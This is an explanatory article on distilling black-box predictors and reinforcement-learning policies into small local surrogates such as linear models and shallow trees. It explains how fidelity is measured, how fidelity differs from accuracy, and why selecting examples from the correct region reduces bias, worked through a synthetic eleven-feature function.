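# Distilling a black-box model or policy into small local surrogates: fidelity, overfitting and the choice of training examples

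## What does it mean to distil a black box into a small local model?

Distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, and the student is smaller. Engineers mostly use distillation to make models cheaper to run, but it can also make them easier to study. If a formula short enough to work through by hand gives almost the same answers as a large neural network, a person can study the formula instead.

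In this second use the teacher is a black box, a trained model that people use only through its outputs because its inner workings are too complicated to follow. For example, a program might take a person's age, education, occupation, weekly hours and capital gains, and return a score for how likely that person is to earn a high income. The program is a function f, and f(x) is the score for a person with features x. A typical f is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Anyone can inspect every tree and still not be able to say why a particular clerk got a low score.

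A black box can also be a policy, a rule that maps each state of the world to an action. For example, the controller of a self-driving vehicle is a policy. The state might consist of the vehicle's position, its speed and the distance to the car in front, and the action is a steering angle and a pressure on a pedal. The controller's action partly determines the next state it receives, whereas the income program's score for one person has no effect on who comes next.

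### Recording outputs and fitting to them

*Surrogate Models*, from the Society of Actuaries, illustrates a three-step method with car-insurance pricing. The first step is to train the black box, the second is to run it on another set of inputs and record its predictions, and the third is to train a readable model on those inputs with the recorded predictions as the target. The readable model is the surrogate (the student), and each input paired with its recorded output is an example. The third step doesn't use the true outcomes, so a surrogate's fidelity (how closely it matches the black box) is scored separately from its accuracy (how closely it matches the truth).

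An early example is TREPAN, an algorithm that queried a trained neural network and grew a decision tree from the answers (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). Rich Caruana and his collaborators later used the same approach to save space and called it model compression. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013), their small networks often matched a large ensemble while using a thousandth as many parameters. The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained the small model on the large one's class probabilities after softening them with a setting called the temperature, which raises the smallest probabilities enough to affect training.

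They wanted the small probabilities because a class label alone leaves out a lot of information. A photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and the label "car" conveys neither fact. On handwritten digits, a small network trained on the labels alone made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match the softened outputs of a large network, which itself made 67. Ba and Caruana captured the same information by fitting to logits. With two classes, the logit is log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the probabilities crowded near 0 and 1. In *RL-LIM*, Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) also fit their surrogates of an income predictor to logits.

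Since the inputs need no labels, whoever fits the student is free to choose them, and the choice affects how well the student performs. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's examples, and after they corrected a single constant, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. When they kept only the 7s and 8s, the student got 13.2% of the test digits wrong even after a similar correction. Ba and Caruana warn that the teacher is most likely to have memorised quirks at its own training inputs, and that a student trained on those inputs copies the quirks.

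### What a reader gets from a small model

The students that Hinton et al. and Ba and Caruana trained were also neural networks, and were no easier to read than their teachers. A model counts as readable if a person can carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time and say what each quantity in it means. Two families of models meet that standard and appear often in this field.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

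g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

To fit it as a surrogate, one looks for the weights that make the squared differences between f(x) and g(x) small over the examples, while a penalty discourages large weights. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, write the penalty in a form that covers the usual variants:

λ [ α Σ|b_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ b_j² ]

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its squared and absolute-value terms. With α = 0 the method is ridge regression, which shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them nonzero, because a squared penalty hardly changes once a weight is close to zero. With α = 1 it is the lasso, whose absolute-value penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so many end at exactly zero.

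A ridge formula gives a weight for every feature. Yoon and colleagues rescaled all features to run from 0 to 1 to make the weights comparable, then averaged the weights over groups of people. Capital gains carried much more weight in the surrogates for people over 25 than in those for younger people. A lasso formula keeps only a shortlist of the features. Craig and colleagues predicted the fuel economy of cars from eight features and fitted a separate lasso for each car. The number of cylinders kept a weight among the least economical cars and dropped out among the most economical.

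The other family is the shallow decision tree. In a tree of depth 3, a reader answers at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether capital gains exceed some amount, and reaches one of at most eight leaves, each with a fixed output. The tree gives a rule in words and a quick way to find out what would change the answer, which *LIMIS*, the 2022 version of the work by Yoon and colleagues, demonstrates on the income predictor. One starts at the person's leaf, climbs the tree, and stops at the nearest condition whose other branch leads to the opposite prediction. For one local-government employee with a high-school education, the nearest change was a job in the federal government. In every case in the demonstration, XGBoost's own prediction switched from low to high when the researchers edited the input this way. This tests the surrogate against the black box, but the experiment could not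 check whether a federal job would raise that person's pay.

### Capacity, underfitting and overfitting

Capacity is the range of functions that a class of models can represent. A linear formula in two features can represent only flat planes, and a depth-3 tree can produce at most eight different outputs. XGBoost and deep networks have much larger capacity.

A model underfits when it misses real patterns in the data, either because training stopped too early or because its model class cannot express them. It overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of someone who has met only two orange tabby cats, both unfriendly, and may conclude that orange cats are generally unfriendly.

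In model compression, the small model's capacity is often not the obstacle. Ba and Caruana trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise speech sounds, and it got 23.1% of them wrong when it learned from the labels. A network of about the same size that imitated a deep ensemble got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a deep network with a similar number of parameters. The shallow design could therefore represent the better function, but ordinary training had failed to find it. A ridge formula is more limited because it is linear. If f bends, a plane will miss the bend however good the training is, so someone has to decide which part of f the plane should match. Hinton and colleagues found a mild version of this capacity limit. When they cut the student down to 30 units per layer, it learned best at intermediate temperatures, where training largely ignores the classes to which the teacher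 gives very low probabilities.

For a small surrogate both failures depend on the examples. With too many examples from unlike parts of the input space the surrogate underfits, and with too few it overfits. Yoon and colleagues describe it in these terms in 2019. *LIMIS* attributes the failure with too few examples to underfitting instead, which is confusing, and the earlier wording is the standard one: a formula that matches its twenty examples perfectly and goes wrong everywhere else has overfitted. (The statistical argument for where the balance lies, in terms of bias and variance, needs more room.)

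### One global surrogate or many local ones

A global surrogate is one readable model that stands in for the black box on all inputs, as TREPAN's tree does. Yoon and colleagues built an artificial function that makes the trouble with this easy to see. It has eleven independent, normally distributed features, and its output is

- X₁ + 2X₂ when X₁₀ is negative,
- X₃ + 2X₄ otherwise.

Each formula holds half the time, so the best single linear fit halves all the weights, to 0.5X₁ + X₂ + 0.5X₃ + X₄. This fit is wrong on both sides of the boundary and accounts for only half of the variance in the output. Worse for a reader, it gives X₁₀ a weight of zero, although X₁₀ decides which formula applies. A linear surrogate trained only on examples from one side can recover the correct formula for that side.

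A local surrogate is a model meant to match the black box only near one input or inside one region. On the fuel-economy data, Craig and colleagues used TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables of data, as the teacher. Its mean squared error on held-out cars was 5.25, compared with 10.81 for one global lasso and 5.59 for lassos fitted car by car, so fitting locally closed most of the gap between the global lasso and TabPFN. These errors are measured against the cars' actual fuel economy, so they don't measure how closely each lasso follows TabPFN.

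"Local" covers two different constructions. In one, the method fits a new surrogate for each input someone asks about, called the query point, using examples picked or weighted for that point. Craig and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues work this way, as does LIME, the best-known method of this kind, which makes its own examples by altering the query point's features. This gives the reader a separate formula for each query point but doesn't show where each formula stops being valid.

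The alternative is to divide the input space once, into a fixed set of regions, and give each region its own simple model. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that do this with a decision tree whose leaves hold small additive models instead of single numbers. The reader can print out the entire surrogate, including the boundaries. For the artificial function above, one split on X₁₀ and two formulas would be enough. But Yoon and colleagues also built a variant in which the boundary is a curve in X₁₀ and X₁₁, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate a curve by using many small regions. A surrogate fitted afresh at each query point needs no explicit boundary, but it does need examples from the same side of the boundary as the query point, and getting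 those is the hard part.

### Explaining the black box or replacing it

People distil black boxes into readable models for two purposes, which set different standards. In the first, the black box stays in use and the surrogate explains it. For example, a bank keeps scoring applicants with XGBoost and uses the surrogate to show an applicant or an auditor what drove the score. Any disagreement between the two models is an error in the explanation, even where the surrogate is closer to the truth. *LIMIS* is mainly meant for this purpose, and it cautions that its output is not the ground truth about how the black box works.

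In the second, the surrogate takes over the decision. Craig and colleagues want this because they think a prediction should be transparent by construction, not explained afterwards. Their linear student makes the final prediction alone, and they fit it mostly to real outcomes. The teacher's predictions determine how much each training example counts, and its prediction at the query point enters the fit as one extra data point. If the teacher predicts no better than a global linear model in cross-validation, the method discards it and returns the global model. That makes sense for a replacement but would not for an explanation, since a poor black box needs explaining as much as a good one. The replacement is also incomplete, because TabPFN still has to run on every new car before the lasso for that car can be fitted, whereas a small tree that has learned a vehicle's policy can control the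 vehicle without its teacher.

### Vocabulary for policies

Most policies that need a surrogate come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that first train an opaque policy and then fit a surrogate to it. Half of those 34 surrogates are decision trees.

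At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward (a number that rates the immediate result) and arrives in a new state. For the vehicle, the reward might be the metres gained in that step, minus a large penalty for a collision. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one drive. Many algorithms use a discount factor to give later rewards somewhat less weight than early ones.

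A policy π is good if its expected return is high. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, even if π would choose a different action, and follows π from the next step on. Some black-box policies are just a network that estimates Q for every available action and a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate. The network's output therefore includes estimates for the actions the policy rejects as well as the one it chooses.

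For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, V(s) equals Q(s,π(s)), and the difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is the expected reward lost by taking action a once instead of the policy's choice. On an empty straight road, a slightly different steering angle loses almost no reward, since the controller can correct it a moment later. Just before a sharp bend, it may lose most of the reward left in the drive. Such a state is called critical, and a surrogate that errs there will crash even if it copies the policy everywhere else.

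## How is fidelity measured, and what does each measure miss?

Researchers measure fidelity by giving the black box and the surrogate the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The score depends on which inputs they test and how they turn the mismatches into a number. Researchers differ on both, so two papers that report "fidelity" may have measured different things.

### Average error at the query points

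The simplest score is the local mean absolute error (LMAE). Take L test inputs x₁, …, x_L, fit a local surrogate g_k for each of them, and compare it with the black box f at that input:

LMAE = (1/L) Σ |g_k(x_k) − f(x_k)|

A perfect LMAE is zero. LMAE has the same units as the output, so it is easy to read but hard to compare across datasets. *LIMIS* includes tests on blog data, where the average target is 6.6, and on news data, where it is about 3,395. An LMAE of 5 would be terrible on the blog data but excellent on the news data.

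The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which two hydrologists proposed in 1970 for models of river flow, removes the units:

NSE = 1 − Σ (f(x_k) − g_k(x_k))² / Σ (f(x_k) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the black box's average output over the test inputs. The fraction divides the surrogates' squared error by the squared error of always predicting f̄. An NSE of 1 is an exact match, 0 means the surrogates do no better than that constant, and a negative value means they do worse. Yoon and colleagues used the same formula in 2019 under the name R².

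Suppose the black box outputs 2, 4 and 6 and the surrogates output 2, 4 and 9. The black box's average output f̄ is 4. The surrogates' squared errors add up to 9, while those of a constant prediction of f̄ add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so the NSE is 1 − 9/8 = −0.125. The surrogates score worse than the constant despite matching two of the three outputs exactly, because squaring gives a single large error so much weight. They do better on LMAE, with an average error of 1 compared with 1.33 for the constant. The two measures can also disagree on real data. When depth-3 trees imitated a neural network on the blog data, a rival method called SILO had a better LMAE than LIMIS but a worse NSE.

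Fidelity to a classifier can be measured by comparing either probabilities or logits. Yoon and colleagues compare logits. A change in probability from 0.45 to 0.55 flips the classification but moves the logit by only 0.40, while a change from 0.99 to 0.999 would rarely matter but moves it by 2.3. A logit score can therefore consist mostly of errors on predictions that were never in doubt. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) instead squares the difference in probabilities, which can be interpreted using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the black box's probability f(x) were correct, a surrogate predicting g(x) would have an expected Brier score exactly (g(x) − f(x))² higher than the black box's.

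### Why a match at the query point proves little

LMAE and NSE test each local surrogate only at its own query point, where many different formulas can match the black box. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the constant 9 and the tangent line 6x − 9 both match exactly. At x = 3.1 the black box outputs 9.61, so the constant is off by 0.61 and the tangent by 0.01. Only the tangent shows that the output rises by about 6 for each unit of x near x = 3.

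A method that returned the constant f(x_k) as its surrogate at each query point x_k would get a perfect LMAE of 0 and a perfect NSE of 1 without showing what any feature does. The scores mean more when the method fits the surrogate without using the black box's output at the query point, as LIMIS does, because the surrogate then has to predict that output. But averaging the black box's outputs for a few similar inputs could also predict it well, and an average has no slopes to show the effect of each feature.

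The usual remedy is to move the input a little and keep the surrogate fixed. *LIMIS* defines the neighbourhood LMAE as

E |g_x(x + n) − f(x + n)|, with n drawn from N(0, σI),

where g_x is the surrogate fitted for x and n is Gaussian noise added independently to every feature. In the x² example with σ = 0.1, the constant has a neighbourhood LMAE of about 0.48 and the tangent has one of 0.01. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018) had already used a squared-error version with five noisy copies of each test input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, report errors both at the point and around it, and warn that the error at the point can mislead because it does not test whether the explanation generalises.

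The size of the neighbourhood can change which surrogate is best. If σ is 1 instead of 0.1, the line with the smallest mean squared error around x = 3 is 6x − 8. Its error is 2, compared with 3 for the tangent, but it gives 10 instead of 9 at x = 3. Plumb and colleagues point out that a tangent depends only on f and x, so it stays the same when the neighbourhood widens. A surrogate that fits a wide neighbourhood well may therefore have some error at the query point.

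Very small neighbourhoods have a different problem. If the black box's output hardly changes under the noise, even a constant gets a low error. Burger's answer is to compare the surrogate with a named reference predictor r on the same inputs:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of g against f) / (mean squared error of r against f)

NSE is the special case in which the reference r is the average black-box output on the test inputs. If r is chosen separately for each neighbourhood, the score shows whether the surrogate captured any of the variation there. The score is undefined if r matches the black box exactly.

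### The choice of test inputs

All of these scores are averages, and an average depends on where its inputs come from. Burger writes this into the definition. The disagreement between g and f is

D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ,

and μ, the distribution of test inputs, doesn't have to be the distribution used to fit g. If one splits the neighbourhood into regions, D_μ is the average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of test inputs that falls in each region.

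Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 query points near its decision boundary. For each query point, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 noisy copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared disagreement between the surrogate and the network was 0.054 overall but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the query point, so the overall average understates the error near the query point by about half. The average is lower because only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, while 78.3% were more than 0.7 away, where the surrogate did better. The surrogate's skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the query point.

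Artificial inputs can also be impossible. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features in census records from the Adult dataset, the same source as the income example. About 73% of the resulting people broke physical constraints, mostly through negative values for capital gains or losses. If someone has zero of both, independent noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Less noise doesn't help, since half of any symmetric noise around zero is negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help either. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

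An input that breaks a constraint does not prove that the surrogate is inaccurate, and strange inputs may be useful for probing a model's robustness. But a bank that explains its decisions to real applicants has little use for a surrogate that is faithful on people with negative capital gains. In another of Burger's experiments, surrogates fitted to LIME's own perturbations had a mean squared error of 0.017 on the nearest real people, compared with 0.006 for surrogates fitted to resampled real neighbours. The test favours the resampled neighbours because it uses real records. It also can't isolate the effect of realism, because LIME's perturbations differed in scale too.

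Recent papers have not settled on one test distribution:

- *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R² on generated data around the query point, so its R² tests something different from the 2019 score of that name.
- *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) takes the root mean squared error over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius.
- *ExplainReduce* (2025) averages the error at real data points, so that lower "fidelity" is better. It measures the error at their nearest real neighbours separately and calls it instability.

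Comparing numbers across these papers is not a valid way to rank methods. A fair comparison would run every method on the same black box and score them on the same inputs.

### Comparing coefficients with the true ones

People usually read a linear surrogate for its weights, so it would be better to check those directly. The absolute weight difference (AWD) does this:

AWD = ‖w − ŵ‖

where w holds the true local coefficients, ŵ holds the surrogate's, and the bars denote the length of the difference. In the eleven-feature example, w is 1 for X₁, 2 for X₂ and 0 for everything else whenever X₁₀ is negative. The single global fit, 0.5X₁ + X₂ + 0.5X₃ + X₄, has an AWD of √2.5, or about 1.58. *LIMIS* reports roughly the same figure for LIME, which means that LIME's local formulas were no closer to the truth than one formula for the whole space. A constant surrogate that matches the output exactly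 has an AWD of √5, about 2.24, so AWD catches the trick that fools LMAE and NSE.

Computing AWD requires knowing w, which is unknown on real data and can't be read from the black box's internals. XGBoost's output, for example, changes in many small steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and a useful local trend exists only once someone has chosen a neighbourhood to average over. *LIMIS* therefore computes AWD only on synthetic functions, and uses the function itself as the black box to avoid training error. The features in those functions are also independent. When two features are nearly duplicates, surrogates with very different weights can make almost the same predictions, which makes a distance between weights harder to interpret.

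### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate can be more accurate than the black box it imitates. Suppose the true value is 10, the black box predicts 13 and the surrogate predicts 11. The surrogate is 2 away from the black box's prediction but only 1 away from the true value, while the black box is 3 away from the true value. This can happen systematically, because a small surrogate fitted to many of a large model's outputs cannot reproduce every quirk the model has memorised, so some of the noise averages out. In one case in *LIMIS*, a random forest predicting the popularity of news articles had a mean absolute error of 3,378, while the depth-3 trees that imitated it had an error of 2,431 and an NSE of just 0.28. The trees would be better than the forest for predicting popularity, but they explain the forest's behaviour poorly.

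The surrogate's mean absolute error can differ from the black box's by at most the LMAE on the same inputs, because |g − y| and |f − y| differ by at most |g − f| on each input. A very faithful surrogate is therefore about as accurate as the black box, whether the black box is good or bad.

A high R² against the model is not enough to call a surrogate very faithful, because the surrogate may still predict real outcomes much worse than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted one global linear surrogate to it. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network. Against the real costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.67 for the surrogate and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained on those costs. The 8% of the network's variance that the surrogate missed evidently mattered a lot for prediction. It is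 less surprising that the surrogate did worse than ordinary regression, which picks the linear formula that best fits the real costs in the training data. No linear surrogate can fit those data better.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices using the middle 80% of the income distribution. The linear surrogate had nearly the same fidelity on that middle group as on the richest 10%, with an R² of about 0.65. However, it predicted the true prices less accurately than the network on the middle group, where its root mean squared error was 0.199 higher, and more accurately on the richest group, where its error was 0.086 lower.

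### Scoring a policy

For a policy with a fixed menu of actions, the counterpart of LMAE is action agreement, the share of n test states in which the surrogate π_S picks the same action as the teacher π_T:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[π_S(s_i) = π_T(s_i)]

Agreement is the fraction of examples on which the surrogate's output matches the original's. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured 97.9% agreement on 20,000 held-out examples from a team of simulated drones. If that rate holds throughout a 200-step episode, each drone's tree differs from its network about four times. They therefore also simulated the original networks, and found that the safety figures derived from the trees were within 0.6 percentage points of those from the simulations.

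When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, exact matches are too rare to be a useful measure, so researchers average the squared distance between the surrogate's action and the original policy's. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that this treats high-value and low-value actions alike. It instead weights each squared error according to the return that followed the action. Action agreement has the same defect, since a mistake in a critical state counts no more than any other.

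The difference in return, J(π_T) − J(π_S), measures the cost directly. J is the expected return from the starting states, which one estimates by running both policies for many episodes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses a known identity to connect it to individual disagreements. If both policies always choose the same action in a given state, then

J(π_T) − J(π_S) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) [Q_S(s, π_T(s)) − V_S(s)]

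The sum runs over the states where the two policies disagree. γ is the discount factor, and d(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The bracket is the extra return the surrogate would get by taking the teacher's action once and then following its own policy. Two surrogates can each agree with the teacher 99% of the time and still lose very different amounts of return. With γ = 0.99, a surrogate loses 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 if the teacher's action is worth 0.01 more in the states where they disagree, and 100 × 0.01 × 5 = 5 if it is worth 5 more.

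Agreement alone therefore guarantees very little. If no single reward exceeds R in size, the worst-case loss of return is 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the rate of disagreement in the states the teacher visits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this equals 20,000Rε. But the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200R, so the bound is uninformative unless agreement exceeds 99%. Garrido-Merchán enumerated all 16,944 reachable states of a small key-and-door game and used the actual loss from each disagreement instead of the worst case. This tightened the bound by a median factor of about 13,700. The calculation requires a complete model of the environment, which a self-driving vehicle doesn't have.

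Return is also closer to accuracy than to fidelity. Two policies can reach the same goal by different routes and earn the same return, so equal returns do not show that one imitates the other. A surrogate can even outperform its teacher. Garrido-Merchán distilled a partially trained teacher into a list of rules, then kept any edit to the rules that raised the return. The edited rules outperformed the teacher in all 15 runs. Where these edits overrode the teacher's choices, they raised the return but lowered fidelity.

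For policies, the choice of test states matters as much as the choice of test inputs did for predictors. Testers usually take the states from the teacher's own episodes, but a surrogate can score well on those and badly on the states it reaches itself. For example, a teacher that drives well is almost never halfway off the road, so its episodes contain little evidence of what the surrogate would do in that position, which it may reach after one early mistake. Testers can check for this by letting the surrogate drive and comparing its action in each state with the one the teacher would have taken.

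## Why can a small model do better with fewer, well-chosen examples?

Extra examples help a surrogate only if its formula can match them along with the examples it already has. When the black box follows different patterns in different places, a small surrogate cannot match all of them, and each example from the wrong place makes it less faithful near the query point. The artificial function with eleven features, which Yoon and colleagues call Syn1, is simple enough to work this out exactly:

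Y = X₁ + 2X₂ if X₁₀ < 0, and Y = X₃ + 2X₄ otherwise.

The function itself serves as the black box, so every label is exact.

### One formula for two patterns

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. With an unlimited supply of examples, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write those weights as

b = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XY],

which holds even when Y is not linear in X. In Syn1 the matrix E[XXᵀ] is the identity, because the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each weight is therefore just the average product of its feature with Y. For X₁ this is

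E[X₁Y] = ½ E[X₁(X₁ + 2X₂)] + ½ E[X₁(X₃ + 2X₄)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

The same calculation gives 1 for X₂, 0.5 for X₃, 1 for X₄ and 0 for everything else. Where X₁₀ is negative, the true weights on the first four features are (1, 2, 0, 0), so the fitted weights (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) are √2.5, or about 1.58, away from them. More data of the same kind would not reduce this error, because it would only make the estimate of the same wrong weights more precise.

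The ½ in the calculation is the share of examples on each side of the boundary. If a share p comes from the wrong side, the weights become (1 − p)(1, 2, 0, 0) + p(0, 0, 1, 2), and their distance from the true weights is p√10, or about 3.16p. The error is therefore proportional to p, and removing all the wrong-side examples reduces it to zero. Buja and colleagues prove more generally that the weights of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear.

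### Eleven good examples, or ten and a bad one

A linear formula in eleven features has twelve unknowns: eleven weights and an intercept. Each exact example supplies one equation. Twelve examples from the correct side are enough to determine the true formula, because inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution practically never give redundant equations. If the intercept is fixed at its true value, zero, eleven examples are enough. A surrogate fitted to those eleven gets every weight right, while one fitted to 2,000 mixed examples is off by about 1.58.

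If we replace one of the eleven with an example from the wrong side, the equations still have an exact solution, so the surrogate matches all eleven examples perfectly. But half the time its weights are more than √10 (about 3.16) from the true weights, which is twice the error of the global fit. The ten good examples determine the weights in ten directions, and the bad example determines them in the eleventh. If the bad example's input extends only slightly in that direction, solving for the weight means dividing by a number close to zero, and the error can be very large.

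Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of examples that must be corrupted to push an estimate beyond any limit. Werner (2026) notes in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* that the breakdown point of least squares is zero. A wrong-side example in Syn1 has a correct label, but it affects the local formula much as a corrupted example would.

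The danger is greatest when the examples are only just sufficient. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) examines the smallest singular value of the input matrix, which measures how well the examples cover their least-covered direction. As one adds parameters to a model, this value is lowest when there are as many parameters as examples, and the variance of the fit generally peaks there. Spare examples protect against mistakes in selection. In Syn1, the typical error is only about 0.2 with 49 good examples and one bad one. So eleven examples suffice if the selection is perfect, but a method that sometimes picks the wrong side needs more.

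### Wide and narrow neighbourhoods

Someone who doesn't know that X₁₀ determines the formula might use the examples closest to the query point, an approach called local regression. Its classical form, LOESS, dates from 1988. As Craig and colleagues describe it, LOESS fits a linear or quadratic formula to the nearest points, giving closer ones more weight. The analyst chooses what fraction of the data to include.

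Choosing how wide a neighbourhood to draw examples from involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error left after averaging the fits from many sets of examples, and variance is how much those fits differ. A wide neighbourhood causes bias because it includes examples that follow other patterns, while a narrow one causes variance because it contains too few examples to determine the weights.

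To see this in Syn1, take 2,000 examples and a query point with X₁₀ = −1 and every other feature at 0. Keep only the examples in which each feature is within a distance h of its value at the query point. The normal distribution gives the expected contents of the neighbourhood, and the last column gives the error due to bias:

| h | Expected number of examples | Share from the wrong side | Distance of weights from the truth |
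|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0% | no fit possible |
| 1 | 21 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 327 | 28% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1,055 | 41% | 1.28 |
| no limit | 2,000 | 50% | 1.58 |

A neighbourhood with h = 1 works well here, but one half as wide would almost certainly be empty, because an example has to be close to the query point in all eleven features at once. If the query point were nearer the boundary, even h = 1 would include some examples from the wrong side.

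The neighbourhood with h = 1 also discards nearly all the useful data, keeping 21 of the roughly 1,000 examples on the correct side. It excludes the others only because they are far away in features that don't affect which formula applies. A selection based on X₁₀ alone would keep all 1,000 and recover the true formula just as well, with far more protection against mistakes. The ideal selection in Syn1 is therefore about half of the 2,000 examples. The benefit comes from leaving out the wrong examples rather than from keeping few.

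A black box that curves everywhere has no large region where one linear formula is exact. Buja and colleagues point out that a linear approximation works better over a narrow range of inputs, so such a function requires a smaller neighbourhood. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), LIME's neighbourhood was too wide for data shaped like two half-moons, so its surrogates picked up global features of the classifier and were less faithful close to the query point.

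LIME can also fail in the opposite direction. It weights each of its artificial examples by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the example's distance from the query point and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. At a distance of 1, an example gets a weight of 0.17 if σ is 0.75, but only e⁻¹⁰⁰ if σ is 0.1. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) tried both widths on a random forest that classified wines. With σ = 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the query point itself, so the many other examples had little effect on the fit, and every coefficient for one of the wines came out as zero.

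Their remedy was to generate the examples close to the query point and weight them equally. A narrow neighbourhood then contains as many examples as a wide one, and for a smooth black box the surrogate's weights approach the black box's true slopes as σ shrinks. This works only for methods that can query the black box on invented inputs, which may be unrealistic. It also does not help with a random forest, whose slope, like XGBoost's, is zero almost everywhere.

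### What can overfitting mean without noise?

Chance affects a surrogate of a deterministic black box because the surrogate depends on which inputs happen to be among its examples. Overfitting is usually explained as learning chance errors in the labels, but these labels have none, because the black box always gives the same output for the same input.

The earlier function f(x) = x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3. The line through its points at x = 3.5 and x = 4 has a slope of 7.5, while the line through its points at x = 2.4 and x = 3.1 has a slope of 5.5. Both lines fit their examples perfectly. Buja and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two sets of five points that lie exactly on one curve but give different least-squares lines. If the curve were straight, every set would give the same line. The part of f that no line can match therefore acts like noise, even though it is fully determined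 by x.

A surrogate overfits when its weights reflect the positions of its examples rather than the behaviour of the black box around the query point. The eleven-example fit with one bad example has zero error on its own examples, but its weights are very wrong. Overfitting causes errors on other inputs, so it matters less for a model that is never used outside the region of its examples, and some methods for distilling policies overfit each regional model on purpose.

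Applying the large-sample variance formula from Buja and colleagues to Syn1 separates the two kinds of error. With n examples, a share p of them from the wrong side, and the intercept fixed at zero, the expected squared distance from the true weights is approximately

10p² + 130p(1 − p)/n.

The term 10p² is the squared bias, and the rest is variance. If 10% of the examples come from the wrong side, 100 examples give 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, and 1,000 examples give 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. Adding examples in the same proportions reduces the variance but not the bias. If p is zero, both terms vanish, so a dozen examples from the correct side can be enough when the labels are exact. With noisy labels, a dozen would not be enough, because there would be variance even on the correct side.

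### Varying the penalty on examples

Yoon and colleagues tested the trade-off by changing how many examples their method selected. For each query point, their selector gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1. They train it by reinforcement learning to minimise

(average error of the surrogates on the probe set) + λ × (average weight given to an example),

where the probe set consists of held-out inputs. This λ is a charge for using examples, unlike the λ in ridge regression and the lasso, which is a charge for large coefficients. A higher λ makes the selector use fewer examples.

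The researchers ran the experiment on Syn1 and on two variants with curved boundaries. As λ rose, the average selection probability fell steadily. Fidelity, measured by LMAE, was best at an intermediate λ and worsened in both directions. They chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the best fidelity on held-out data. For Syn2, whose boundary is X₁₀ + exp(X₁₁) = 1, they chose 0.5.

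This fits the bias-variance account, but it does not directly test how many examples are best, because changing λ changes which examples the selector picks as well as how many. The poor results at low λ are also surprising. With λ = 0, the selector can use every example without penalty, but it can still give the wrong-side ones zero weight, and it is trained only to improve fidelity. A perfect search would therefore do at least as well on the probe set with λ = 0 as with any other value. Worse fidelity at low λ must come from an imperfect search or from a selector that overfits the probe set. *LIMIS* offers an explanation of this sort, that too small a penalty does too little to push the selector toward the most relevant examples. If that is right, the penalty is useful mainly because it helps train the selector.

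Fewer examples can help each local fit, but the selector still needs a large training set to choose from. On Syn1, *LIMIS* reports an average distance from the true weights of 0.55 with 500 training examples, 0.21 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 2,000. By the 3.16p rule, putting about 5% of the weight on the wrong side would alone produce an error of 0.16.

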